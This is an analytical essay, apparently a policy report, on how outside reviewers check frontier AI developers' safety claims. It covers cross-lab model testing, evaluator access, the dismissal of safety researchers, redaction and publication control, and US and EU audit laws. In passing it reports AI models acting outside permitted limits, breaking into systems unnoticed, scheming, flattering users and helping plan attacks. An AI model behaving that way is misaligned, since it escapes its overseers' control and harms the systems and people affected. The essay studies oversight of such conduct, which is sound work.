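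Both companies warned against ranking the models by these scores, with good reason. Anthropic ran the Claude models without extended thinking, a mode in which they reason at length before answering, while o3 always reasons. That difference may explain some of o3's lead, though reasoning doesn't always help, since Opus 4 did worse on scheming in OpenAI's tests with reasoning turned on. Anthropic's paper is also inconsistent about o4-mini. The summary rates it level with Claude or better overall, but a later passage groups it with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 as worse in many respects.

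OpenAI's tests had a different bias. For one test, OpenAI searched for conversations that would trick its own models into ignoring their instructions, then replayed them to Claude. Claude did very well, as OpenAI expected, because nobody had searched for tricks that work on Claude. Any laboratory that reuses its in-house tests is likely to overrate its rival for the same reason. In another test, Claude seemed weaker than o3 until OpenAI allowed for mistakes by its automatic grader.

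The scores were already out of date when the papers appeared, because OpenAI had launched GPT-5 earlier that month. The lasting value is in what each company learned about its blind spots. OpenAI wrote that most of the weaknesses Anthropic found matched its existing research priorities, which is mildly reassuring about OpenAI's own testing but also means that Anthropic found few surprises. The subjects Anthropic chose to test were less familiar, such as whether a model would report its user's wrongdoing to the press.

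### Whether rivals go easy on each other

Neither company used the exercise simply to attack or protect a competitor. Anthropic reported that a rival's model matched or beat its own, which was against its commercial interest. It also published examples of another of the rival's models helping to plan attacks. The companies exchanged results before publication to avoid misunderstandings. A tester with limited access needs that chance to correct mistakes, but the exchange also lets companies bargain over what to leave out.

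The temptation to keep quiet about faults would grow if exchanges became regular, as OpenAI seemed to hope when it wrote of "future iterations". Suppose each laboratory has found a serious fault in the other's model, and that when a fault is published, the criticised company loses 10 points and the critic gains 4. If both publish, each ends up 6 points worse off than if both had kept quiet. In a single exchange, each laboratory does better by publishing, whatever the other does.

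Suppose the two laboratories expect to meet again, and that if one breaks the silence, both will publish everything from then on. The one that breaks it gains 4 points once but loses 6 in every later round, so keeping quiet scores better on average as long as the chance of each further round is above 40%. These numbers are invented, and a laboratory may also care about safety or its reputation for candour. But a regular programme needs a way to prevent this silence, such as having each laboratory give its raw results to a third party before the two compare them.

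Rivals can also miss the same problems without agreeing to. Flattery turned up in almost every model from both companies, and developers may stop seeing such a common fault as a fault. Anthropic added to this risk by using Claude as both interviewer and judge, because Claude may overlook the same behaviour in another model that it overlooks in itself. Bowman and colleagues argued that no single team can explore all the useful scenarios, and pooling tests from several laboratories would help. It would help more if some of the tests came from people outside the industry.

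Secrecy limits rivals more firmly, because companies are least willing to show their training code to competitors. Rivals will therefore mostly test finished models from the outside. Few outsiders are better equipped to check how a model tends to behave, but rivals can't check whether a filter was running on all of the company's traffic or whether managers followed the safety policy.

A laboratory can learn from a rival's failures without being given access or offering anything in return. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic built a test based on part of the attack and ran it on its own models. Across this and similar tests, Claude Mythos 5 was the most prone of these models to act outside its permitted limits. This kind of checking requires companies to describe their incidents in enough detail for others to recreate them.

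### Staff who talk to evaluators

Outside evaluators also need employees who are willing to talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety and alignment. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the break-in.

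Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said that he received no details and nothing in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni said that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property.

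Wang said that OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. By her account, she had once needed the inbox for her work and could not get the IT department to remove her access afterwards. She too thinks the stated reasons are unconvincing, but her own explanation does not involve evaluators.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that all three broke clear rules on handling sensitive information, and told reporters they had done so more than once. In a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders referred to a breach beyond what the three had described, and denied that raising safety concerns played any part. OpenAI gave no details in these statements, and said it generally keeps employment matters private. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

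The two accounts overlap more than the dispute suggests. OpenAI said that the mishandling of information went *beyond* work with an outside evaluation group, which implies that this work was part of the complaint. People familiar with the matter had also told the Wall Street Journal, which Mowshowitz quotes, that the case concerned confidential information allegedly shared with a safety organisation. Contact with evaluators therefore seems to have played some part in at least one of the dismissals. The public does not know what information was shared, whether sharing it broke a rule that staff could have understood, or whether it was the real reason for dismissal.

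There is evidence for both readings. Before his dismissal, Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and was glad to be allowed to say so, which counts against the idea that the company punishes all criticism. But OpenAI dismissed its main contact with the investigators within weeks of their embarrassing report. Mowshowitz distrusts OpenAI's explanation because of its record, but accepts that it may have legal and ethical reasons for not saying more.

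Whoever is right, fear among the remaining staff makes their silence less informative. Suppose a claim has a 20% chance of being flawed, and ten employees would know about any flaw. If each has a 20% chance of telling the reviewer about a flaw, the reviewer would hear of it 89% of the time, and hearing nothing would lower the chance of a flaw to 2.6%. If fear cuts each employee's chance of speaking to 5%, the reviewer would hear of a flaw only 40% of the time, and hearing nothing would lower the chance of a flaw only to 13%. During its review of the pilot report, METR asked Anthropic whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the evidence behind it. A "no" is reassuring only if employees feel safe enough to speak.

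In a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees, the three asked the company to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. Its agreements with assessors the following month set restrictive rules for these conversations, such as a list of approved employees. Anthropic was more open when it asked METR to investigate break-ins by its own models. The agreement gives METR access to employees and lets those employees share confidential information with it, initially for eight weeks.

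A permission like Anthropic's should name the few things that staff must still withhold, such as passwords and the model's weights. Employees should be able to talk to the reviewer without a manager present, and the reviewer should be able to choose whom to approach. The reviewer should also be told when one of these employees leaves the company, and be free to interview that person afterwards.

These protections can't give employees immunity from dismissal. A company has to be able to dismiss someone who passes secrets to a competitor, and an employee who expects to lose their job for other reasons might approach a reviewer just to gain protection. A fairer rule would let the company suspend the person's access immediately, but require it to state its reasons in writing, including what information was shared and who received it. A board committee would then examine the evidence before the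 dismissal became final. Outsiders still wouldn't see the personnel file, but they would know that someone other than the managers under review had read it.

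## Publishing the verdict

A developer that shows a reviewer everything can still control what the public learns. It may have the power to correct errors in the reviewer's text, redact confidential facts, approve the wording, or block publication. Approval and blocking are forms of editorial control, the power to change, delay or block what a reviewer publishes, beyond removing confidential facts. Readers need to know which of these powers the developer held, even if it never used them, because each affects how much they can learn from a published report and what they should conclude if none appears.

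### How each power changes what readers can conclude

Letting the developer suggest corrections does little harm if the reviewer decides which ones to accept. Outsiders misread logs, and the developer's staff can quickly spot the mistakes. But a company's comments can change a report's emphasis and tone, as OpenAI's did with the Hugging Face report, and readers see only the final version. If the developer can comment but cannot block publication, and no report appears, the reviewer either chose not to publish or has not finished.

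Redaction leaves the verdict but removes some of the reasons for it, so readers have to take more of it on trust. When a report doesn't mention a subject, they also can't tell whether the reviewer found nothing or the developer removed a finding.

Giving a developer the power to approve verdicts before publication harms favourable verdicts most. In the running example of 1,000 claims, a careful reviewer passes 60 flawed claims and 720 sound ones, and rejects 140 flawed claims and 80 sound ones. Suppose the developer gets half of the rejections in each group changed to passes. Then 130 of the 890 published passes are flawed, and the chance that a passed claim is flawed rises from 7.7% to 14.6%.

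A veto leaves a favourable verdict as informative as before, but makes a missing review hard to interpret. Suppose the developer blocks every adverse verdict and sends only half of its claims for review, without announcing which. A claim with no published review then has a 28% chance of being flawed, not far above the original 20%, because most such claims were never reviewed. If readers knew that the claim had been reviewed, the absence of a published verdict would raise the chance to 64%.

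A developer can also benefit from a veto without using it. A reviewer who fears that the developer will block a harsh report may soften it in advance, which has much the same effect as letting the developer approve the wording.

### Terms that METR has worked under

Anthropic had a general veto over METR's May 2026 review of its argument about automated research, but it let METR publish the finding that the evidence was inadequate. But METR had agreed with the rating, so Anthropic never had to decide whether to block a review that rejected it.

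In the *Frontier Risk Report*, published the same month, METR had more freedom. It first wrote a private report for each of the four companies, and each company approved which non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve it, but they saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier agreements that required it to submit some evaluation reports for approval.

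A company could also avoid bad publicity by leaving the project before it approved the release of its information, and no one outside would learn that it had taken part. Nothing suggests that any company did this, but readers can't rule out that a fifth one joined, disliked its private report and left. The companies that stayed may therefore have been those with less damaging reports.

METR also set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to the main assessment. Omitting such claims is good practice in any report, but avoiding comparisons is a bigger loss because a government or customer may well want to know which company is the most careful. METR said that its need for good relationships with the companies had influenced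 such choices, and that it stood by its conclusions.

### The negotiations over embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator learns far more than a reviewer who only reads a document, so both sides have more at stake in the publication terms. In September 2026 Dario Amodei said that external evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. In October, however, Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had been seeking strict editorial control as recently as 5 October. One proposal for protecting trade secrets was to have company employees watch the embedded teams at work, which might discourage other staff from speaking frankly.

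Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and choice of what to publish, while it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

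These replies are compatible with much of what the two people said. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over some evaluators, and a company that gives up approval of the full text can still control much of what is published through redaction. How much depends on the definition of "confidential". Reuters saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. If the term covers everything the public doesn't already know, it covers nearly all the evidence an embedded evaluator gathers. Another person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that information the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risk.

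By 8 October the talks between Anthropic and some evaluators seemed to have progressed, and on 15 October Anthropic announced terms with three levels. Reuters reported that evaluators at the lowest level do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the two higher levels can publish without approval and can publicly challenge any redactions Anthropic makes. METR is at the highest level, where Anthropic can't veto its findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices, and can require only narrowly defined redactions.

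SecureBio is at the lowest level. Anthropic has a reasonable case for checking SecureBio's text before publication, because SecureBio is reviewing a chapter on chemical and biological weapons and a careless sentence could help someone build one. But for that Anthropic needs only the power to remove dangerous details, not to approve the whole report. Anthropic also said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review, so SecureBio has a reason to please Anthropic while Anthropic has the most control over its text. Anthropic could remove that incentive by promising the wider rights after a fixed period or a set number of completed reviews, whatever the verdicts.

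The table compares these terms with those of METR's November assessment of how far AI speeds up research at Anthropic.

| Review | Control over publication | What the developer could redact | What the reviewer could say about redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's May 2026 review | Anthropic could block it | Anthropic made no redactions | That there were none |
| *Frontier Risk Report* | No company approval, but companies could leave silently | Any non-public information about the company | METR noted those it thought highly relevant |
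| Anthropic's lowest level, October 2026 | Anthropic must approve | Covered by the power of approval | Not announced |
| Anthropic's two higher levels, October 2026 | No approval needed | Narrowly defined information | Evaluators may challenge them publicly without revealing the content |
| METR's November 2026 assessment | METR could publish its main conclusions | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic had redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it |

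### METR's report on research acceleration at Anthropic

On 5 November 2026 METR published two documents about Anthropic, both based on the same access to its internal data. In one, METR reviewed the claims about automated research in Anthropic's August risk report and agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. In the other, METR made its own assessment of how fast Anthropic was improving its models in October and how much of that speed was due to AI.

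METR did the review as part of the larger assessment, so an error in the shared evidence could affect both documents. Readers could easily mistake them for separate confirmations. They could also easily apply the favourable verdict on the July models to October, but it doesn't cover the faster progress that the assessment describes.

The assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October, and METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact anything non-public. It allowed METR to publish its main conclusions, including that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before. But METR said Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for those conclusions. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and acknowledged that readers would have to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

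For example, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which are limits on data, computing power or new ideas that could stop progress from speeding up further. METR found no significant bottleneck likely to prevent further progress in the next 12 months. This is one of its most worrying findings, but METR had changed its mind about individual bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information, and it wasn't confident in its final view. Other experts might have read the same data differently. Anthropic had also withheld a small amount of relevant information from METR that it considered too sensitive.

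Mowshowitz, commenting on the assessment, thought METR was implying that it had published only the part of its argument it was allowed to make, and that the full case was stronger. He may be right, but METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. The redacted evidence may therefore not all support the same conclusion.

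Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". McCandlish, who is also the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, gave a fuller defence in a post that ETV Bharat reproduced. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what was speeding up Anthropic's research would be commercially damaging and would give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

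The argument is good for some of the evidence. A competitor could use data on which changes to training had helped most, and publishing the data could not be undone. The argument is much weaker for evidence such as staff opinions of how much AI helps them, and METR was able to report in general terms what surveys and interviews had found. The same redactions protect both the public and Anthropic's lead over its competitors, so readers can't tell which purpose decided a close case. McCandlish also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks. If Anthropic includes evidence there that it had removed from METR's report, its case for those redactions will look much weaker.

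Anthropic didn't use its powers to remove every embarrassing finding. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's finding that the company's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration". METR was also able to disclose that the private version was less certain than the public one. Brinsa reports that Anthropic thought its private estimate of just under a factor of two was more likely to be too high than too low, which makes its public wording easier to defend.

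McCandlish said that this assessment began well before the arrangement for embedded evaluators and was separate from it. But the narrower redactions announced in October might not have made much difference. METR's assessment relied heavily on details of computing power and training, and Anthropic's announcement gave both as examples of commercially sensitive information. Letting evaluators publish without approval does little to help readers check a verdict if the best evidence for it is legitimately secret.

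### Remedies and what they cost

A public register would help readers interpret a missing report. Before a review began, the developer would record who was doing it, which claim they were examining and when the verdict was due. Readers would then notice if a company left a review partway through or if a verdict never appeared.

The main drawback of a register is that some companies would refuse to take part. METR offered the silent exit to preserve good relationships, and without it one or more of the four companies might have stayed away. A register would also cast suspicion on reviews that end for harmless reasons, such as a cancelled product. In the running example, if a fifth of favourable reviews never appeared, a missing review would mean a 40% chance of a flaw instead of 64%. The register could record a reason for each cancellation, preferably confirmed by the reviewer. It would also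 have to cover informal advice, or a developer could ask for a private opinion first and register only the reviews it expected to pass.

A redaction statement is much easier to provide. METR puts a short statement at the top of its reports about whether the developer removed anything important to METR's conclusions. Such statements can also list the kinds of material removed. Lucas Sato gave such a list for METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, in reply to a comment on the forum LessWrong. The redactions covered details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report to OpenAI. He said none of them affected the conclusions. The list would be more useful in the report itself.

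The weakness of such a statement is that the reviewer decides what counts as important. In the *Frontier Risk Report*, companies removed several interesting details that supported key claims, but METR did not think them significant enough to mention in its statement. A reviewer who wants to be invited back may set the threshold for importance too high. The reviewer could also report how many passages the developer removed and from which sections, which requires no judgement about importance. This would do the developer little harm, though disclosing a redaction in a very specific section can itself reveal something about what was removed.

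When the redactions matter as much as they did in METR's November report, readers need a table of the withheld evidence. Each entry could state the type of evidence, the conclusion it supports, the reason for withholding it, and whether the reviewer would reach the same conclusion without it. The reviewer could also state which way the evidence points. Readers who distrust one kind of evidence, such as staff surveys, could then see how much of the verdict depends on it.

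Writing such a table takes time, and the developer may want to redact the descriptions too. METR found that it could not clearly describe some of Anthropic's redactions without revealing what it had agreed to withhold. Even the direction of a result can be secret. If a table listed evidence about a new training method as strongly supporting faster progress, competitors would learn that the method was worth trying. Readers also still have to rely on the reviewer's interpretation, because they can't see the evidence.

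Full disclosure to a second reviewer addresses that problem. METR has already done this kind of review for redactions in Anthropic's own documents. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists among its evidence a version of an earlier Anthropic report with five passages that the public could not read. METR could judge whether those passages mattered, but no second reviewer did the same for the evidence missing from METR's November report. A second reviewer could read the full text and publish a single page on whether the evidence supports the conclusions. In the example, if the first reviewer has a 50% chance of being deferential, a claim that reviewer passes has a 14.6% chance of being flawed. A pass from a careful second reviewer lowers that chance to 5.4%, provided that the two don't tend to miss the same things.

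Each additional reader is another possible source of leaks. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public AI models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. A second reviewer would also have to come from the same small pool of experts and would have less time for other work. If the first reviewer chose the second, or both relied on the developer for access, their agreement would be much less reassuring.

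A regulator could read the full text instead, and might have the power to act on it. Following a suggestion by the writer Kelsey Piper, Mowshowitz proposed that Congress subpoena Anthropic to see the unredacted report. A subpoena would not depend on the company's goodwill. But politicians may leak or misread a technical document, and a company that expects a subpoena has a reason to show its reviewers less or ask them to write less down. Developers are more likely to accept a reading by technical staff who are bound to secrecy, though the public would then have to trust the regulator as well as the reviewer.

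A right to publish dissent places little burden on the developer. Reviewers can use it to object to a redaction, as METR now can under Anthropic's October terms, or to disagree with their own colleagues. The main estimate in METR's November report, for example, was the view of most, but not all, of the staff who had worked on it. Readers can learn more from a report that discloses a split among reviewers, such as five to one, than from one that gives only a single figure.

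However, outsiders can't judge a dispute about evidence they can't see. If a reviewer calls a redaction unjustified and the developer calls it essential, readers will probably believe whichever side they already trusted. Reviewers may also not use their right to object, as METR's reluctance to contest redactions in the *Frontier Risk Report* suggests. Objecting would be easier if the contract required reviewers to state whether they thought each major redaction was justified. An objection would then be a routine part of the report and less likely to look like an attack on the company.

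Finally, the contract needs a deadline for the developer's reply. A developer that can't block a review can still delay it until the model has been on sale for months and few people care about the verdict. Short deadlines are feasible. METR published its May review 11 days after delivering the finished text to Anthropic, and its November report a week after the assessment ended.

A developer short of time may redact more than necessary as a precaution, or overlook a detail that helps an attacker. Checking a long report also takes up the time of the staff who know the system best, perhaps just before a launch. A deadline of two weeks, with one short extension for a long or unusually sensitive report, would reduce these problems. If a redaction was still in dispute when time ran out, the reviewer could publish the verdict and everything not in dispute, and mark where the disputed passages were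 removed. The developer could then not delay the verdict by stalling, and the reviewer would not have to reveal a possible secret to publish on time.

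## Laws and bodies that supervise reviewers

A law can require a developer to have its claims reviewed, and it can make the reviewer answer to someone other than the developer. Requiring review may achieve little if the reviewer answers only to the developer. In Gujarat, compulsory audits became much more truthful only when outsiders began to assign, pay and check the auditors. Illinois has made audits compulsory for large AI developers, California has arranged to vet the auditors, and a bill in Congress would do both.

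### What each set of rules requires

Illinois's SB 315 is the first US law to require outside audits of frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models. From 1 January 2028, every large frontier developer must hire an independent third party each year to audit its compliance with the law and assess its internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California and New York also have frontier safety laws, but these only require developers to describe how they use outside assessors, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

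In Illinois, an auditor and the developer it audits can't have a financial interest in each other apart from the audit fee, which can't depend on the result, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. That might exclude a firm like Accenture, which has a joint business with Anthropic, though lawyers could argue about whether a partnership is a "financial interest". It's also unclear whether free use of models counts as one. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on the website of Sen. Jerry McNerney's office.

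Illinois auditors can see unredacted versions of the documents a developer publishes, as Wilson Sonsini notes. The developer must also keep each unredacted audit report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years, according to DLA Piper (2026). An investigator could therefore check after an accident what the auditor had known. But the developer chooses the auditor, and much of the audit checks whether the company followed a safety framework it wrote itself.

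California's governor signed two laws on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. SB 813 requires a state agency to certify independent verification organisations by 1 January 2028, the day Illinois's audit requirement begins. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes it as a voluntary framework, so developers can ignore it. A company facing an Illinois audit could choose a California-certified reviewer, but a company seeking a lenient auditor would have no reason to.

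Signing the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but a binding law, the AI Act, backs it. Signatories must have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate any model that poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes of models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A company can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. The first exception depends partly on the developer's own judgement of safety, which is what an evaluator would be checking. The second allows for the shortage of evaluators, but a company may also fail to find one because it offers poor terms.

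Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI send their safety reports, with any outside evaluations, to the EU's AI Office, and publish summaries only where this helps to assess or reduce the risk. The European Commission can fine a company that breaks the AI Act's rules for these models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that refuses to sign the code, as Meta did, must still show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

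No such law backs the White House accord of 29 September 2026, which Mascellino (2026) describes as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", and a board committee to receive the findings. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, notes that the accord does not name a common auditor or a single method of testing. The board committee is useful because it gives the reviewer someone to report to besides the managers. But the company sets the standard for the external review, which judges whether the controls work as the company intends.

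| Rules | Who needs a review | Who reviews | Test of independence | What the public sees | Penalty for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, yearly from 2028 | An auditor the developer hires | No financial interest beyond a fee that ignores the result | Redactions allowed, but the developer keeps the full report | Civil penalties, through the attorney general |
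| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nobody | State-certified verifiers and registered auditors | State standards | Nothing, unless a developer seeks a review | None for going without |
| EU code of practice | Signatories, for models with systemic risk | Qualified outsiders the developer appoints | No financial or managerial dependence on the developer | A summary, where needed | Fines under the AI Act |
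| White House accord | The six signatories | An auditor or evaluator | The word "independent" | No promise | None |
| FRONTIER Act bill: audit | Developers with over $50m in revenue and at least $1bn in AI spending over three years | An auditor the developer hires | As in Illinois | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | Up to $1m per violation per day |
| FRONTIER Act bill: verification | Developers with over $5bn in revenue and at least $10bn in AI spending over three years | A federally licensed verifier the developer hires | Conditions of the licence | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | Up to $1m per violation per day |

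### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act is still a bill. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees that day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). By 1 December Trahan was rewriting it and might go ahead without Obernolte, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The bill will lapse unless it passes before this Congress ends in early January 2027, and a member would then have to reintroduce it in a House that Democrats will control.

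The original bill would stop states from imposing new audit duties on AI developers, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists Illinois's law among the bill's targets. In November Trahan released an outline of a rewrite that would preserve stricter state laws, but she did not release the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The rewrite would also add audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. Another Democrat, Ted Lieu, is drafting a separate bill on testing and auditing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

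The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in the US House of Representatives, would require two kinds of review. A yearly audit, similar to Illinois's, would check whether a company followed its framework. The very largest developers would also need a licensed verifier to judge continually whether their frameworks and practices are good enough, so they could not pass review just by following a weak framework.

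Under the bill's odd definition of "good enough", a developer must reduce a model's catastrophic risk until the anticipated benefits outweigh the remaining risk, given the size and likelihood of each. A verifier would therefore have to estimate benefits as well as dangers, and the developer knows most about the benefits and has a strong incentive to exaggerate them. The test also lets a company take larger risks with a more useful model, even if the people exposed to the risk gain little from the model.

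The reporting terms are stronger. At least every six months, the verifier sends its report to the developer and a new Under Secretary of Commerce at the same time, so the developer has no right to approve it first. The developer has 14 days to explain what it will do about any recommendations, and the verifier then has seven days to judge whether the response is adequate. The report must describe any material limits on the verifier's access. If officials think the developer has redacted too much from the public version, the Under Secretary can read the full text and rule on the dispute.

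A verifier that decides an earlier favourable finding no longer holds must report this within seven days. If it believes a catastrophe may be imminent, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model for 45 days, or for renewable periods of 90 days after a full written finding. When METR thought in 2026 that Anthropic had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold, it had no such official to report to and could only tell the company and the public.

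### Four models

In the first model, the developer hires and pays a private auditor, and a public body supervises the auditor. The supervisor decides who may do the work, sets standards, inspects finished reviews and expels bad reviewers. US accounting has worked this way since 2002. Auditors risk expulsion if they are lenient, but the client still chooses among the licensed firms. Assigning auditors at random and paying them from a pooled fund would make them less dependent on the client, but none of the laws above requires either.

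Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, developed a more ambitious scheme with Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic. In their regulatory markets, the government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a ceiling on some risk, and licenses private regulators that can credibly achieve them. Every developer must hire one of these regulators and obey its rules. The regulators compete to find better or cheaper methods, and the government withdraws a regulator's licence if its clients miss the targets. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers partly follow this model, because each applicant for a licence proposes its own benchmarks, methods and procedure for correcting faults. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, prefers this to writing detailed technical standards into law, because good practice changes quickly.

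Competition will favour lenient regulators unless the government can tell good regulators from bad ones by their results. That is feasible for frequent harms such as fraud, but hard for catastrophes. Suppose one regulator's clients run a 1% yearly risk of a disaster and another's run a 0.1% risk. The first regulator still has about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without a disaster, and the second about a 99% chance. An official who didn't already know which regulator was lax would learn almost nothing from ten years without a disaster. The government would need intermediate results, such as how often surprise tests defeat the clients' safeguards.

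In the third model, a public institute does the testing. The UK's AI Security Institute receives models from developers, often before release. Its own staff test them for dangerous abilities, attack their safeguards, and give the developer the findings. The institute is not a regulator, doesn't certify models as safe, and has no legal power to demand access or delay a release. Developers don't pay its staff, but it relies on them to provide the models. By contrast, the European Commission can use the AI Act to require access to a general-purpose model, evaluate it or appoint experts to do so, and fine a company that refuses. How well it uses these powers will depend on whether it can recruit people able to run the tests.

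The fourth model is to investigate after something has gone wrong. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates every civil aviation accident in the country and some other transport accidents. It has five members, no more than three from one political party. It can criticise the regulator freely because it neither writes nor enforces the safety rules. It can subpoena evidence, and it invites the manufacturer, the airline and others to join as "parties" because they know the equipment, but it controls the investigation and writes the findings alone. Courts can't use its reports as evidence in claims for damages, so companies have less reason to dispute the wording.

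METR needed OpenAI's invitation to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. In US aviation accidents, the National Transportation Safety Board leads the investigation and decides whether the company can take part. After a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX in January 2024, Boeing gave reporters information about the investigation without permission, and the board cut off Boeing's access to the evidence investigators were gathering. An AI board with similar powers could have examined OpenAI's response to the break-in, which was outside METR's scope.

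An accident board can investigate only the incidents it hears about. An aircraft crash is obvious, but a model can break into a system without anyone noticing for months, as an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 did. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred. The Under Secretary could then order a new assessment, but the Act would not create a separate board, so nobody would be responsible for checking whether the Under Secretary had missed something.

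These arrangements suit different claims. A public institute is well placed to test what a model can do, especially where the danger involves classified knowledge. An auditor can better establish whether managers followed a policy. When a developer's account of an accident is in doubt, neither can adequately replace an investigator with subpoena power.

### Who checks the auditors

Supervision usually starts with accreditation, in which an accrediting body checks a reviewer's qualifications and procedures and may watch it carry out a review. Accreditation can exclude amateurs but not lenient auditors, as in Gujarat, so a supervisor also has to look at finished work.

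The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board supervises the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. Congress created it in 2002 after the collapse of Enron. It inspects firms annually if they have more than 100 such clients, and most others at least every three years. Its inspectors, not the firm, choose which of the firm's audits to examine. They read the working papers that record what the auditors did, question the team, and publish the most serious faults.

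In its 2021 inspections, the board found at least one serious deficiency in 34% of the audits it examined. The figure rose to 40% in 2022 and 46% in 2023, then fell to 39% in 2024. The four largest firms did better, at 26% in 2023 and 20% in 2024. Such a deficiency means that the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence, though the accounts may still have been right. The board picks many audits because they look risky, so the rates don't describe the average audit, and changes from year to year may partly reflect which audits the inspectors chose.

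Even so, these audits were done by licensed professionals who follow detailed standards and know that their work may be inspected. AI reviewers have less settled standards, and nobody yet inspects their working papers, so their rate is unlikely to be lower.

Inspection seems to make auditors stricter. Phillip Lamoreaux, an accounting researcher, studied auditors of foreign companies listed in the US. He compared auditors in countries that let the board inspect them with auditors in countries that refused. Auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might not survive, and they reported more weaknesses in clients' controls. Countries that refused may have differed in other ways, but the result fits the evidence on back-checks from Gujarat.

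Inspectors read an audit's working papers after the audit is finished, so a firm that knows which audits they will inspect can improve the papers first. Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG staff obtained confidential lists of the audits that the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board planned to inspect from current and former board employees, and revised the files for those audits. In 2019 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the board, fined KPMG $50 million for this and for cheating in training exams. A supervisor of AI reviewers should keep secret which reviews it plans to inspect and take copies of the working papers when each review ends.

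Finding faults also does little unless someone acts on them. The board's inspectors had found serious problems at a small audit firm, BF Borgers, before the commission banned it in May 2024. The commission said the firm's defective work had by then gone into more than 1,500 filings.

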